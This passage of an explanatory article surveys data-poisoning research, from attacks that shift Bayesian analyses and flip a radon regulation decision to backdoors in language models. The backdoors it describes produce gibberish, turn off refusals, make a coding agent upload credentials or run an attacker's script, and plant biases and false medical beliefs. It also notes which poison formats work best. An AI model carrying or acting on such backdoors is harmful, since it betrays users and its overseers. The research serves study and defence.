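One search method therefore allows fractional weights at first. It starts with every weight at 1, estimates the gradient from samples, and takes a small step down the gradient. If the new weights break the budget or another limit, it moves them to the nearest point within the limits. It repeats this until further steps bring almost no improvement, and then the attacker rounds the weights. A weight of 0.3 becomes 0, which deletes the data point, while a weight of 0.8 goes back to 1. If rounding requires more changes than the budget allows, the attacker keeps the changes to the weights with the largest fractional parts.

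Another search keeps the weights as whole numbers. At each step, the attacker recalculates the gradient, considers each deletion or extra copy that the limits still allow, and makes the one with the largest predicted improvement. This avoids rounding but requires new samples for every change. On a housing dataset, a 30-change attack took about 82 seconds with this search and 18 seconds with a relax-then-round search.

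The fastest method, which takes under six seconds, calculates the gradient once and uses the whole budget on the top-ranked observations. But every change moves the posterior, so the ranking goes out of date. In the drug example, an attacker with a budget of three would delete the 8, copy the −2 and then delete the 3, because those have the largest gradients in the table. The first two changes bring the average to the target of 0, and the third moves it past the target to −0.75. An attacker who recalculated after the second change would find that every gradient was zero and stop.

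Carreau and colleagues found the same in a simulated regression with 100 observations. Ranking once matched the target clearly worse than the other searches, and above a budget of 30 its match got worse as the budget grew. Rounding also hurt the relax-then-round searches, which began to fall behind at budgets above 40.

An attacker who doesn't mind side effects may prefer the crude method of ranking once. In another test, the researchers attacked a spam classifier that had learned from 979 text messages. The word "your" was a sign of spam, and the attacker wanted the model to treat it as a sign of legitimate messages. With 25 changes, ranking once made the model assign this a probability of more than 90%. Neither of the more careful searches reached that level at any budget tested. The target also required the other words to keep their old meanings, which limited how far those searches could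 push this one.

### Boston house prices

The housing test used 404 records from the Boston housing data, a standard dataset from 1978. The analyst fits a linear model that predicts prices from 13 features, and the attacker wants the number of rooms to look irrelevant. To build the target posterior, Carreau and colleagues averaged each parameter over the clean posterior, set the coefficient for rooms to zero, simulated a dataset from those values and calculated its posterior.

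Thirty changes, about 7% of the records, lowered the estimated coefficient from 3.2 to 0.8. With about 12% changed, the posterior was concentrated near zero. The attack deleted expensive homes with many rooms and cheap homes with few, the records that most clearly show price rising with the number of rooms. It also copied an outlier that had many rooms but a middling price. The estimated effect of a house's age, which the attack was not meant to change, barely moved.

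The attacker did not need to know the analyst's prior. The analyst used a horseshoe prior, which pulls weak effects towards zero. Attacks computed with that same prior lowered the coefficient to 0.74 on average. Attacks computed with an ordinary, very wide prior lowered it further, to 0.57, though they matched the rest of the target slightly less well.

A confident prior helped protect the analyst. When the prior put the coefficient near 3.0 with a variance of 0.1, the attacks still lowered the estimate to between 0.67 and 0.88. With a variance of 0.01, the estimate stayed between 1.38 and 1.59. This prior helped because it was centred close to the clean estimate. An equally confident prior centred on the wrong value would have resisted honest data just as strongly.

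### The Mexican microcredit trial

A randomised trial in Mexico assigned 16,560 businesses either to microcredit (small loans) or to a control group. Carreau and colleagues analysed the results with a simple model in which each business's profit is a baseline, plus the effect of microcredit if the business was in the treated group, plus noise. On the unaltered data, the estimated effect was −4.71 and the 95% interval included zero, so a policymaker would probably see no reliable case for expanding the programme.

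The researchers then allowed 20 deletions or copies, equal to 0.12% of the data, and chose a target that strongly favoured a positive effect. The estimate rose to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43, turning a discouraging result into an apparent benefit.

The result before the attack was weak, however. Its posterior standard deviation was 6.02, larger than the estimate itself, so the data did not establish whether the effect was positive or negative. After the attack, the interval excluded zero, but its lower limit was only 0.02. An analyst who noticed that limit would be more cautious than one who checked only whether the interval included zero and so reported a benefit.

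Much of the sensitivity comes from one extreme business in the treated group, and deleting it alone raises the estimate noticeably. Yet when the researchers allowed a single change and set a moderate target, their search deleted a different business, and the estimate rose only to −3.67. Deleting the extreme business would also have lowered the model's estimate of how much profits vary, and the moderate target did not allow for that. The search chose the extreme business only after the researchers set a target with a far larger effect.

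### Aiming at a few numbers instead of the whole posterior

An attacker who wants microcredit to look profitable has no reason to care what the analyst believes about the variability of profits. But the KL divergence compares the two distributions in full, so the attacker has to specify a target for every parameter, and every mismatch increases the divergence.

Naveiro and colleagues removed this requirement by using a different measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It takes a family of functions of θ, with a limit on their size, and finds the one whose average differs most between the two distributions:

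MMD(P, Q) = max over f in the family of ( E_P[f(θ)] − E_Q[f(θ)] )

If the family is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. But the attacker can choose a family built from a few quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as one coefficient. The squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between their averages:

MMD² = Σⱼ ( E_w[hⱼ(θ)] − E_A[hⱼ(θ)] )²

Now the attacker needs to name only the desired averages. If Δⱼ is the current difference for quantity j, the gradient for observation i is

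gradientᵢ = 2 Σⱼ Δⱼ Cov_w( hⱼ(θ), log p(xᵢ | θ) )

The covariance is positive when an observation fits better at high values of hⱼ, and such an observation pulls the average up. If the average is higher than the attacker wants, the gradient is positive and the attacker deletes the observation. In the drug example, the 8 is again the best record to delete and the −2 the best to copy.

This freedom makes the attacker's problem non-convex, unlike the KL version, so a downhill search can stop short of the best answer. Naveiro and colleagues prove only that the search gets close to a point where no small step helps, and how close depends on the number of samples per step.

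An attack that targets one parameter and leaves the others free can also disturb the others. The researchers simulated 200 observations with two strongly correlated predictors and tried to move the average of the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. With 100 changes allowed, a deliberately large number, an attack on that average alone succeeded, but the second coefficient went from −0.8 to about 0.7. When predictors rise and fall together, the data determine their combined effect much more precisely than their separate effects, so lowering one coefficient raises the other. An attack that tried to preserve the rest of the posterior lowered the first coefficient only to about 0.5, while the second stayed near −0.6. At a correlation of 0.2, the two attacks performed alike.

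An attacker can also target the uncertainty of an estimate. On the same simulated data, the researchers increased the variance of the first coefficient from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28 while keeping its average within about 0.15 of the clean value. An attacker who would benefit from delay could use this to make a regulator wait for more evidence.

One realistic test used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the clean data, frequent flooding was associated with higher zinc levels, with a coefficient of 0.42 and an interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A developer hoping to build on flood-prone land might want to hide that link. Deleting 20 samples, or 13%, lowered the coefficient to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

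The samples deleted in the more effective attack were not obvious outliers. Naveiro and colleagues also scored each site by how strongly it seemed to support the flooding effect and deleted the 20 with the highest scores. The interval for the effect still lay above zero, from 0.05 to 0.48. Only eight of those sites were among the 20 that the more effective attack removed.

### Reversing a decision

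An attacker usually wants a different decision, and the analyst's beliefs matter only as a means to it. In Bayesian decision theory, the decision maker gives each action a utility that depends on θ and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utilities are averages over the posterior, so the attacker can target them directly. For each rival action d, define the gap

g_d(θ) = utility of d − utility of the attacker's preferred action

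The decision maker will choose the attacker's action if the posterior average of every gap is below zero. With only two actions, there is only one gap, so the attacker has to push just one average below zero.

Naveiro and colleagues tested this on a survey of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil, in 919 homes across the 85 counties of Minnesota. A regulator must decide whether to require work on a new home in Lake County without knowing its radon level. The work costs 2,000. Doing nothing has a health cost of 700 for each picocurie of radon per litre of air, up to a maximum of 50,000. The gap is therefore

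average gap = expected health cost − 2,000

On the clean data, the expected health cost for the home's basement is 2,188. The gap is 188, and the regulator requires the work.

The attacker, perhaps a developer who wants to avoid the expense, may delete homes from the survey, but none in Lake County. This restriction makes the attack harder to notice. The attacker can still influence Lake County's estimate because the statistical model is hierarchical. Each county has its own average, but the model assumes these averages vary around a shared trend that depends on soil uranium. Lake County's estimate therefore partly uses measurements from other counties.

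The attack succeeded by deleting seven homes from the data: two in Carver County, two in Marshall, and one each in Cottonwood, McLeod and St. Louis. Without them, the expected health cost is 1,976 and the gap is −24, so the regulator's best choice is to do nothing. The researchers had aimed for a gap of −50 to leave a margin of safety. The attack missed that target, but any negative gap reverses the decision.

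To find out why the attack worked, they calculated the cost from the average value of each parameter. This gives slightly different totals, about 2,165 before the attack and 1,947 after it. Most of the drop, about 173, came from a lower predicted radon level for Lake County. The other 46 came from a smaller estimate of how much radon varies between similar homes. This spread matters because the model works with the logarithm of radon. A wider spread on that scale raises the expected cost, because it adds more at very high readings than it saves at low ones.

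This may explain why the attack deleted two Carver County homes with low radon, even though it was meant to make radon look less dangerous. Unusually low readings widen the estimated spread just as unusually high ones do. Deleting the two homes raised the expected cost in Carver County, but the attacker cared only about Lake County.

### Changing the recorded values

Deleting one record and copying another has the same effect as overwriting the first with the second. In the drug example, the attacker could have changed the 8 to −2 instead. An attacker who can invent values has more options. Changing the 8 to −12 would put the average at −2 and make the drug look harmful, though no patient's blood pressure rose by 12 points.

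Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday studied attacks of this kind in 2026. According to Naveiro and colleagues, the study allowed the attacker to alter continuous data values and covered models with exponential-family likelihoods and conjugate priors. In these models, which include many textbook ones such as the bell curve in the drug example, the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior and can be written down exactly. Like Carreau and colleagues, Caballero and colleagues used the KL divergence, so the attacker still has to specify a complete target.

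Altering a value gives the attacker more control over the posterior than deleting or copying data, but it creates a false record that the analyst could catch by checking the patient's notes. Naveiro and colleagues suggest combining alterations with deletions and copies, but have not tested this.

### What the attacker has to know and control

These experiments assume a white-box attacker who can also access the dataset before the analyst does. The Boston results suggest that an attacker's wrong guess about the prior matters little when there is plenty of data. None of these studies tested an attacker who knew only some of the records or assumed the wrong form of likelihood.

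An employee or contractor who prepares the data could meet these conditions, as could the owner of a dataset that a regulator relies on. If the regulator publishes its cost-benefit method, an attacker would also have the utilities needed to attack a decision. An outsider who can only post on the web could not meet the conditions, because they cannot delete other people's records.

Removing duplicates would stop attacks that rely on copying, but Carreau and colleagues point out that real datasets often contain genuine duplicates and the attacker can switch to deletions alone. Deletions are harder to detect. A published hash or record count would expose deletions made after publication, but not those made while someone was still assembling the data.

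The radon decision was also close before the attack. Naveiro and colleagues picked Lake County for its small margin, and the attacker had to lower the expected health cost by less than 9% to reverse the decision. Six deletions reduced the gap to 0.0, so their search needed a seventh. The experiment shows that a few deletions in other counties can reverse a close decision, but it does not show how many of a regulator's decisions are that close.

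### Using the same calculation as an audit

An analyst can run the attack on their own data to see how fragile a conclusion is. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed such a check in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, though without an attacker in mind. Survey teams fail to reach some people and lose other people's answers, and the population a policy affects always differs somewhat from the one studied. If a conclusion depends on a handful of records, any of these problems could overturn it.

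Trying every possible set of deletions is infeasible. In *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024) calculate that there are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to drop 0.1% of the businesses in the microcredit trial. At one minute per analysis, trying them all would take about 10⁴⁸ years.

Broderick and colleagues use weights instead. They calculate how fast the result changes as each observation's weight decreases from 1, rank the observations by that influence, and add up the largest influences in the direction that would overturn the conclusion. The sum is approximate because it treats the effects of separate deletions as independent. The analyst then reruns the analysis without the top-ranked observations. If the conclusion changes, the analyst has shown directly, rather than estimated, that deleting those few records overturns it.

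In the microcredit trial, removing just one of about 16,500 businesses changed the sign of the estimated effect. In an Oregon study of Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, removing less than 1% of the data changed the sign of the estimated effect on some health outcomes. Other results that Broderick and colleagues examined held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

The difference depends mainly on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data. A standard error doesn't show this ratio, because it divides the noise by the square root of the sample size and so shrinks as the sample grows. For the microcredit trial, multiplying the posterior standard deviation of 6.02 by the square root of 16,560 gives a noise level of about 775. The estimated effect, −4.71, is less than 1% of that. Collecting more data of the same kind would narrow the interval, but dropping a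 fixed percentage of the records could still move the estimate about as far.

Carreau and colleagues, who studied deliberate attacks, found the same dependence on noise. They made 10 changes to simulated datasets of 100 observations with a true slope of 0.3. With very little noise the changes had almost no effect, but with a noise standard deviation of 1.0 the estimated slope fell to about 0.05. They attribute the larger effect to outliers, which give the attacker more extreme records to choose from. Broderick and colleagues show that results can also be fragile when the data has no gross outliers and the model is correct. In a study of cash payments to poor families in Mexico, they found that trimming extreme outcomes did not necessarily make the results more robust.

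The audit is better at finding fragility than at ruling it out. It ranks observations only once, on the clean data, so an attacker who searches more thoroughly could still overturn a conclusion that survives it. Naveiro and colleagues note that their own one-time ranking is essentially the same calculation when the attacker can only delete data and wants to move a single average. On the Meuse data, their ranking failed to bring the flooding coefficient to zero even with 40 deletions, while a search that kept recalculating nearly did so with 20.

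Nguyen and colleagues extended the audit to models fit with MCMC. An observation's influence on a posterior mean is the covariance between the quantity of interest and that observation's log-likelihood, which the analyst can estimate from the samples already drawn. These estimates are noisy, so Nguyen and colleagues also calculate the uncertainty of each one. The method was accurate for linear regression but gave mixed results for hierarchical models like the one in the radon case. For hierarchical models, an analyst has more reason to run the full attack, or at least to refit the model without the records that the audit flags.

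Broderick and colleagues recommend treating results that fail as less likely to hold in populations that differ even slightly from the one in the study. They do not advise throwing these results out.

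## Poisoning language models: hidden triggers and general damage

Unlike the attackers in the microcredit and radon studies, most people who might want to poison a language model can only add documents to an enormous training set. A few hundred documents can plant a hidden trigger, and in the main experiments the number needed did not grow with the size of the training set. But damage to a model's general quality depends on the share of the data that the attacker controls.

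### 250 documents at every size

Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack on a language model by the percentage of the training data it needed, for example 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so if the percentage were fixed, an attacker would need more documents to poison them, and they would be harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and is the source of the 250-document figure. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

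The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. That came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount per parameter, making eight set-ups in all. For each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and they ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

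A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To measure this, the researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 20 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly degraded.

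The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest model, where the share was more than 20 times as large, at 0.0035%.

Large and small models also usually made similar progress in learning the trigger after training on the same number of poisoned documents, although the large models had trained on far more clean text by then. Their progress was most similar in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

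Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between 100 and 250. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn, since any nonsense counts, and other behaviours have required different numbers of documents.

### Why a count can matter more than a share

The spam filter shows how this is possible. The original example had 100 messages in each class, and 2 of the legitimate ones contained "prize". Suppose an attacker gets 20 more messages containing the word into the pile that the owner marks as legitimate. Now 22 of 120 legitimate messages contain it, so its likelihood under "legitimate" rises from 0.02 to 0.18, and its ratio falls from 20 to about 2.2.

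In a mailbox with 10,000 messages in each class, 200 legitimate messages already contain "prize". If the attacker adds 20 more, 220 of 10,020 contain it, and the ratio falls only to about 18. The attacker would need to add 2,000 messages to bring the ratio down to 2.2.

Now suppose the 20 messages contain an invented word the filter has never seen, such as "vornik". With add-one smoothing, the word's likelihood in the small mailbox is 1/102 under "spam" and 21/122 under "legitimate", a ratio of about 1/18. In the large mailbox, the likelihoods are 1/10,002 and 21/10,022, a ratio of about 1/21.

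| Likelihood ratio | 100 messages per class | 10,000 messages per class |
|---|---|---|
| "prize", before the attack | 20 | 20 |
| "prize", after 20 poisoned messages | 2.2 | 18 |
| "vornik", after 20 poisoned messages | 1/18 | 1/21 |

In either mailbox, adding "vornik" to a spam message that mentions a prize cancels most or all of the evidence from "prize".

If each class starts with n messages and the attacker adds k, the two ratios are

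ratio for "prize" = 0.4(n + k) / (0.02n + k)

ratio for "vornik" = (n + k + 2) / ((n + 2)(k + 1))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by n leaves only k/n, so the result depends on the ratio of poison to clean data. In the second formula, when n is much larger than k, the terms in n cancel and the ratio is close to 1/(k + 1), which depends only on the number of poisoned messages. Adding clean messages doesn't dilute the poison's effect, because it makes "vornik" rarer in both classes equally and none of those messages contain the word.

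A backdoor trigger is like "vornik" because an attacker can choose a string that ordinary text almost never contains. The comparison is only an illustration, since a language model keeps no table of word counts. It also doesn't explain the threshold, because the filter's ratio for "vornik" changes smoothly from the first poisoned message, whereas 100 documents were too few to give the language models a working backdoor.

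### Switching languages and switching off refusals

Souly and colleagues then tried a less crude behaviour, in which the trigger makes a model switch from English to German. Full training runs are expensive, so they used Pythia, whose developers had published copies of the open models saved throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point. Each poisoned example contained a trigger of three Latin words, followed by 300 tokens of text translated into German.

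The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Their grouping also mattered somewhat. A model trains on data in batches and adjusts its weights after each one. When the researchers put many poisoned examples in a batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, and putting the same number of poisoned examples into fewer batches provides fewer adjustments.

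Another test used batches made entirely of poisoned examples. The researchers inserted them after the model had trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches, keeping the size of each adjustment the same. In every case the attack worked well after four poisoned batches. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed can therefore vary widely between set-ups, even when the amount of clean data hardly affects it.

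The fine-tuning experiments tested a more dangerous attack, in which the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the number of ordinary, harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. None of the extra harmless examples contained the trigger, so they did nothing to correct the model's response to it.

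Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Its success rate fell over at least 1,700 more steps, and in one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the last. Backdoors that had all started near 100% success faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they had tested only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about the cause.

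Clean training also helped the attacker in one way, by making the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Immediately after some of the poisoning runs, the model sometimes switched language in response to strings that only resembled the trigger, and a little clean training stopped most of these errors. Some planted behaviours survive later safety training, but the pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested did not.

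### Replications and exceptions

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found a similar pattern with a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a coding agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. They trained it to continue its normal work but also upload the user's credentials to the attacker once the system date reached 2026.

Across 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000. When the researchers grouped the runs by poisoned share, they found no steady trend. This supports the constant-count result, but over a narrower range, because the clean data varied only fourfold, compared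 with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In one case, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses were nearly identical, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the difference.

The clean examples did help keep the backdoor hidden. Among successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models misfired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

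Backdooring a model during a small fine-tuning job can take far fewer poisoned examples. In Lelle's adapter experiments, 19 poisoned examples (3.5% of the training data) produced a backdoor that worked about half the time. With 23, it worked more than 90% of the time.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that 250 poisoned documents were not enough to create a working backdoor. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that work at a command line. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The agent never did so in any of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents. With 2,500, it did so on at most 1.4% of test prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked.

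This does not refute the constant-count result. The behaviour was harder to learn, and the backdoor had to last through several more stages of training before the test. Results from the runs with few poisoned documents were also too erratic to distinguish the effect of their number from that of their share of the training data. With 50,000 documents, for example, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and each figure comes from one run.

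Hu and colleagues successfully attacked models by poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset. One of their triggers was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a victim's computer. It succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, again counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts worked. In a single attempt, the largest model ran the command about half the time. All three models were trained on the same amount of poison, so the larger ones learned more from it. Nobody has publicly repeated these pretraining experiments at the size of a leading commercial model, and the 13-billion-parameter runs remain the largest test of whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow.

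*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a stranger result from fine-tuning. Training Qwen3-8B on 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced the planted behaviour at most 4% of the time, while a mixture of 2,500 poisoned and 97,500 clean examples produced it 92% of the time. The 92% figure comes from one run, but it conflicts with both simple rules, because the attack became stronger when the count and the share of poison both fell. Clean data can apparently help a model learn a planted behaviour, and the spam filter case does not explain why.

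### General damage depends on the share

Poison Fountain aims to cause general damage. This is like changing the ratio for "prize", because the poison has to compete with all the ordinary text from which a model learns how language works.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how this kind of damage grows. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with different amounts of poison, and compared each one with a clean model of the same design trained for as long. The poison consisted of short conversations in which a trigger led to gibberish or a French translation. They tested the models on clean text, so they measured harm to ordinary language, not whether the trigger worked.

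Their measure was again perplexity, this time for predicting text that people had written:

perplexity = exp( −average of log p(next token | earlier tokens) )

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. If poisoning lowers that probability to 1/22, the perplexity rises to 22. The relative increase, written Δ, is 22/20 − 1, or 10%.

With ε as the poisoned share of the training tokens, Halder and colleagues found that the increase approximately followed a power law:

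Δ ≈ C εᵃ

The exponent a determines how quickly the harm shrinks as the share of poison falls.

| Exponent a | Damage left after cutting the poisoned share to a tenth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/100 |
| 1 | 1/10 |
| 0.5 | about 1/3 |

In their experiments the exponent was not a whole number. It changed during training, and at the end of the standard training budget it was higher for larger models.

A law based on shares works against an attacker with a fixed number of documents, because every clean document the developer adds lowers ε, the attacker's share. Controlling 1% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues would take 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length they used. That is some 6,000 times as many documents as they needed to plant the trigger.

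### Why smooth theory predicts a square law

A fractional exponent is surprising, because the simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. Take a model with one adjustable number, θ. Its loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is θ²/2 on clean data and (θ − 10)²/2 on poisoned data. The clean data favour θ = 0 and the poison favours θ = 10. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε) θ²/2 + ε (θ − 10)²/2

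The lowest point of this curve is at θ = 10ε, where the clean loss is (10ε)²/2 = 50ε². With 1% poison, θ moves to 0.1 and the clean loss rises by 0.005. With 2% poison, θ moves to 0.2 and the clean loss rises by 0.02, four times as much.

The same thing happens in models with many parameters. A little poison moves the best setting by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so this small move raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance, and therefore to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that if the losses are smooth enough and the clean data have a well-defined best setting, the leading exponent must be a whole number, and is normally 2. A fractional exponent therefore means that one of these conditions fails.

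### How heavy-tailed data break it

Data are heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter. One example is a quantity U, never smaller than 1, that exceeds a level t with probability

P(U > t) = t^(−q)

If q is 2, one value in 100 is above 10 and one in 10,000 is above 100. A smaller q makes extreme values more common.

In such data, rare examples contain much of the information the learner needs, but a learner that gives them full weight also gives full weight to extreme poison. A common compromise is to cap the weight of any single example at τ. Graham's limits on each word's spam probability did something similar. Lowering τ reduces the poison's influence but also discards more information from legitimate examples.

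Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression in which both effects have exact sizes. When data are plentiful, the error from lost information shrinks like τ^(−(q−1)), and the error from poison grows like ετ. The best cap balances the two:

τ^(−(q−1)) = ετ, so τ = ε^(−1/q)

Each error is then proportional to ε^(1−1/q), and the damage is proportional to its square, ε^(2−2/q). The damage exponent is 1 when q = 2 and 1.5 when q = 4, and it approaches 2 as q grows and the tails become lighter. The square law fails because the best cap depends on the amount of poison, so adding poison also changes how much honest information the learner gives up.

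The exponent changes when each parameter has only a few examples. Most parameters then receive no poison, but a few receive a poisoned example with too little clean data to outweigh it, whereas plentiful data gives every parameter a diluted amount of poison. With few examples, the damage from poison is ετ² and the damage from lost information is τ^(−q). Balancing these gives ε^(q/(q+2)), or ε^0.5 when q = 2, so even a large cut in the amount of poison would leave much of the damage. Simulations of the simplified model matched both formulas.

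The connection to language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time is the cap. A model learns some patterns quickly and barely learns others before training stops. Longer training reaches more of the slow patterns, where poison has the most influence. In one model with 168 million parameters, they found the heavy-tailed pattern that this explanation requires. But they also had to assume that training lasts about as long as the two effects take to balance, and they describe the link as an open question. They warn that the power law may not hold for very small shares, so it cannot be used to estimate how much general harm 250 documents would do.

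### Planted biases

A company or government might prefer a model that works well but is biased in its favour. Such a bias usually has no trigger, because the attacker wants it to appear in everyday answers. Clean examples therefore work against the bias, as they do with "prize".

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted biases in models using text that never mentioned the subject of the bias. They told one model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and to give short answers to general questions. They then threw out every answer that referred to the target or seemed to favour it, and fine-tuned other models on the innocent-looking answers that remained, such as a temperature conversion or a one-line definition of a software term.

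Afterwards they asked the models to name their favourites in various categories and counted how often the target came up:

| Model trained on the text | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Versions trained on clean text scored zero. The attack usually worked, but its strength varied greatly across models and targets, and an attacker could not count on a particular result.

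In these experiments, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Training Gemma 3 on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as training it on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Draganov and colleagues note that this contradicts Souly and colleagues' result. The two findings are compatible if the missing trigger explains the difference, as the spam filter results suggest, but neither team tested that explanation directly.

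The effect also depended on the type of prompt. In a set of 5,000 examples, answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, made the model name the target more than half the time. With more constrained prompts, the rate was below 20%, probably because short factual answers give little opportunity to express an attitude. The product preferences that Graf and colleagues planted during pretraining were much weaker.

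### Planted false beliefs

Medicine is an obvious target for false beliefs because a wrong answer can injure someone. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used pretraining dataset. According to a summary by NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, replacing just 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. That is about six times the share that planted the gibberish trigger in the 13-billion-parameter model.

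Attackers can also add false medical advice during fine-tuning. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* reports that as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data rose, models recommended a dangerous drug combination more often and the covid-19 vaccine less often. We would expect this gradual change from the "prize" example, because the models had already been trained on a lot of accurate text about vaccines.

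Overwriting a fact a model has already learned may take much more poison. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of existing models on plausible false claims, each paired with the true version. When 50% to 100% of this material was false, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from correct to false. The changes were abrupt, and the models' confidence did not drop noticeably. Their commonsense reasoning got worse, but their overall performance held up, so a general test would have missed the problem. The errors carried over only partly to other languages.

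These percentages are not directly comparable with those from the medical study. The medical study tested for an increase in harmful answers, which is a much less demanding test than reversing most answers about particular facts. The attacker in *Layer of Truth* also controlled at least half of the new material on those facts.

The form of the poisoned documents can matter more than the amount of poison. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of teaching their agents to run the attacker's script. Some documents showed sample conversations in which an assistant ran the script after seeing the trigger. Others looked like ordinary technical notes, manuals and forum answers, and stated the rule as fact. With the file-path trigger and the same amount of poison, the largest model ran the script on 3.2% of prompts after training on the conversations and on 92.7% after training on the statements.

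The researchers think that sample conversations teach a habit, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while a stated rule works more like knowledge, which the later training doesn't contradict. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the more effective poison is also harder to spot, because it reads like normal documentation.

A model can adopt claims from documents it would identify as machine-written. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained a Llama model on machine-written documents that presented invented facts as true. Before training, the model rated the documents on most subjects as very likely to be machine-written, but training still led it to adopt many of the facts. Afterwards, it rated documents on those subjects as more realistic.

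## Crafting inputs that a trained model misjudges

An attacker who cannot reach the training data can still try evasion, by sending the finished model an input that it misjudges.

With its original, clean counts, the spam filter gives a message containing "prize" odds of 20 to 1 of being spam. If "agenda" and "minutes" each occur in 2 of the 100 spam messages and 30 of the 100 legitimate ones, each word has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.30, or 1/15. A spammer can add both words to the end of the message.

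| Words in the message | Odds of spam | Probability of spam | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 20 | 95% | 3.0 |
| prize, agenda | 20/15 = 1.33 | 57% | 0.3 |
| prize, agenda, minutes | 20/225 = 0.089 | 8% | −2.4 |

Two words are enough to get the message delivered. The filter counts them as evidence about who wrote the message because they are more common in legitimate mail, but anyone can type them.

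### Rewriting lies to pass as true stories

Spammers once had to find such words by trial and error, but a language model can now do the rewriting. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested this on lie detection in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, using 505 short personal stories, 243 true and 262 invented.

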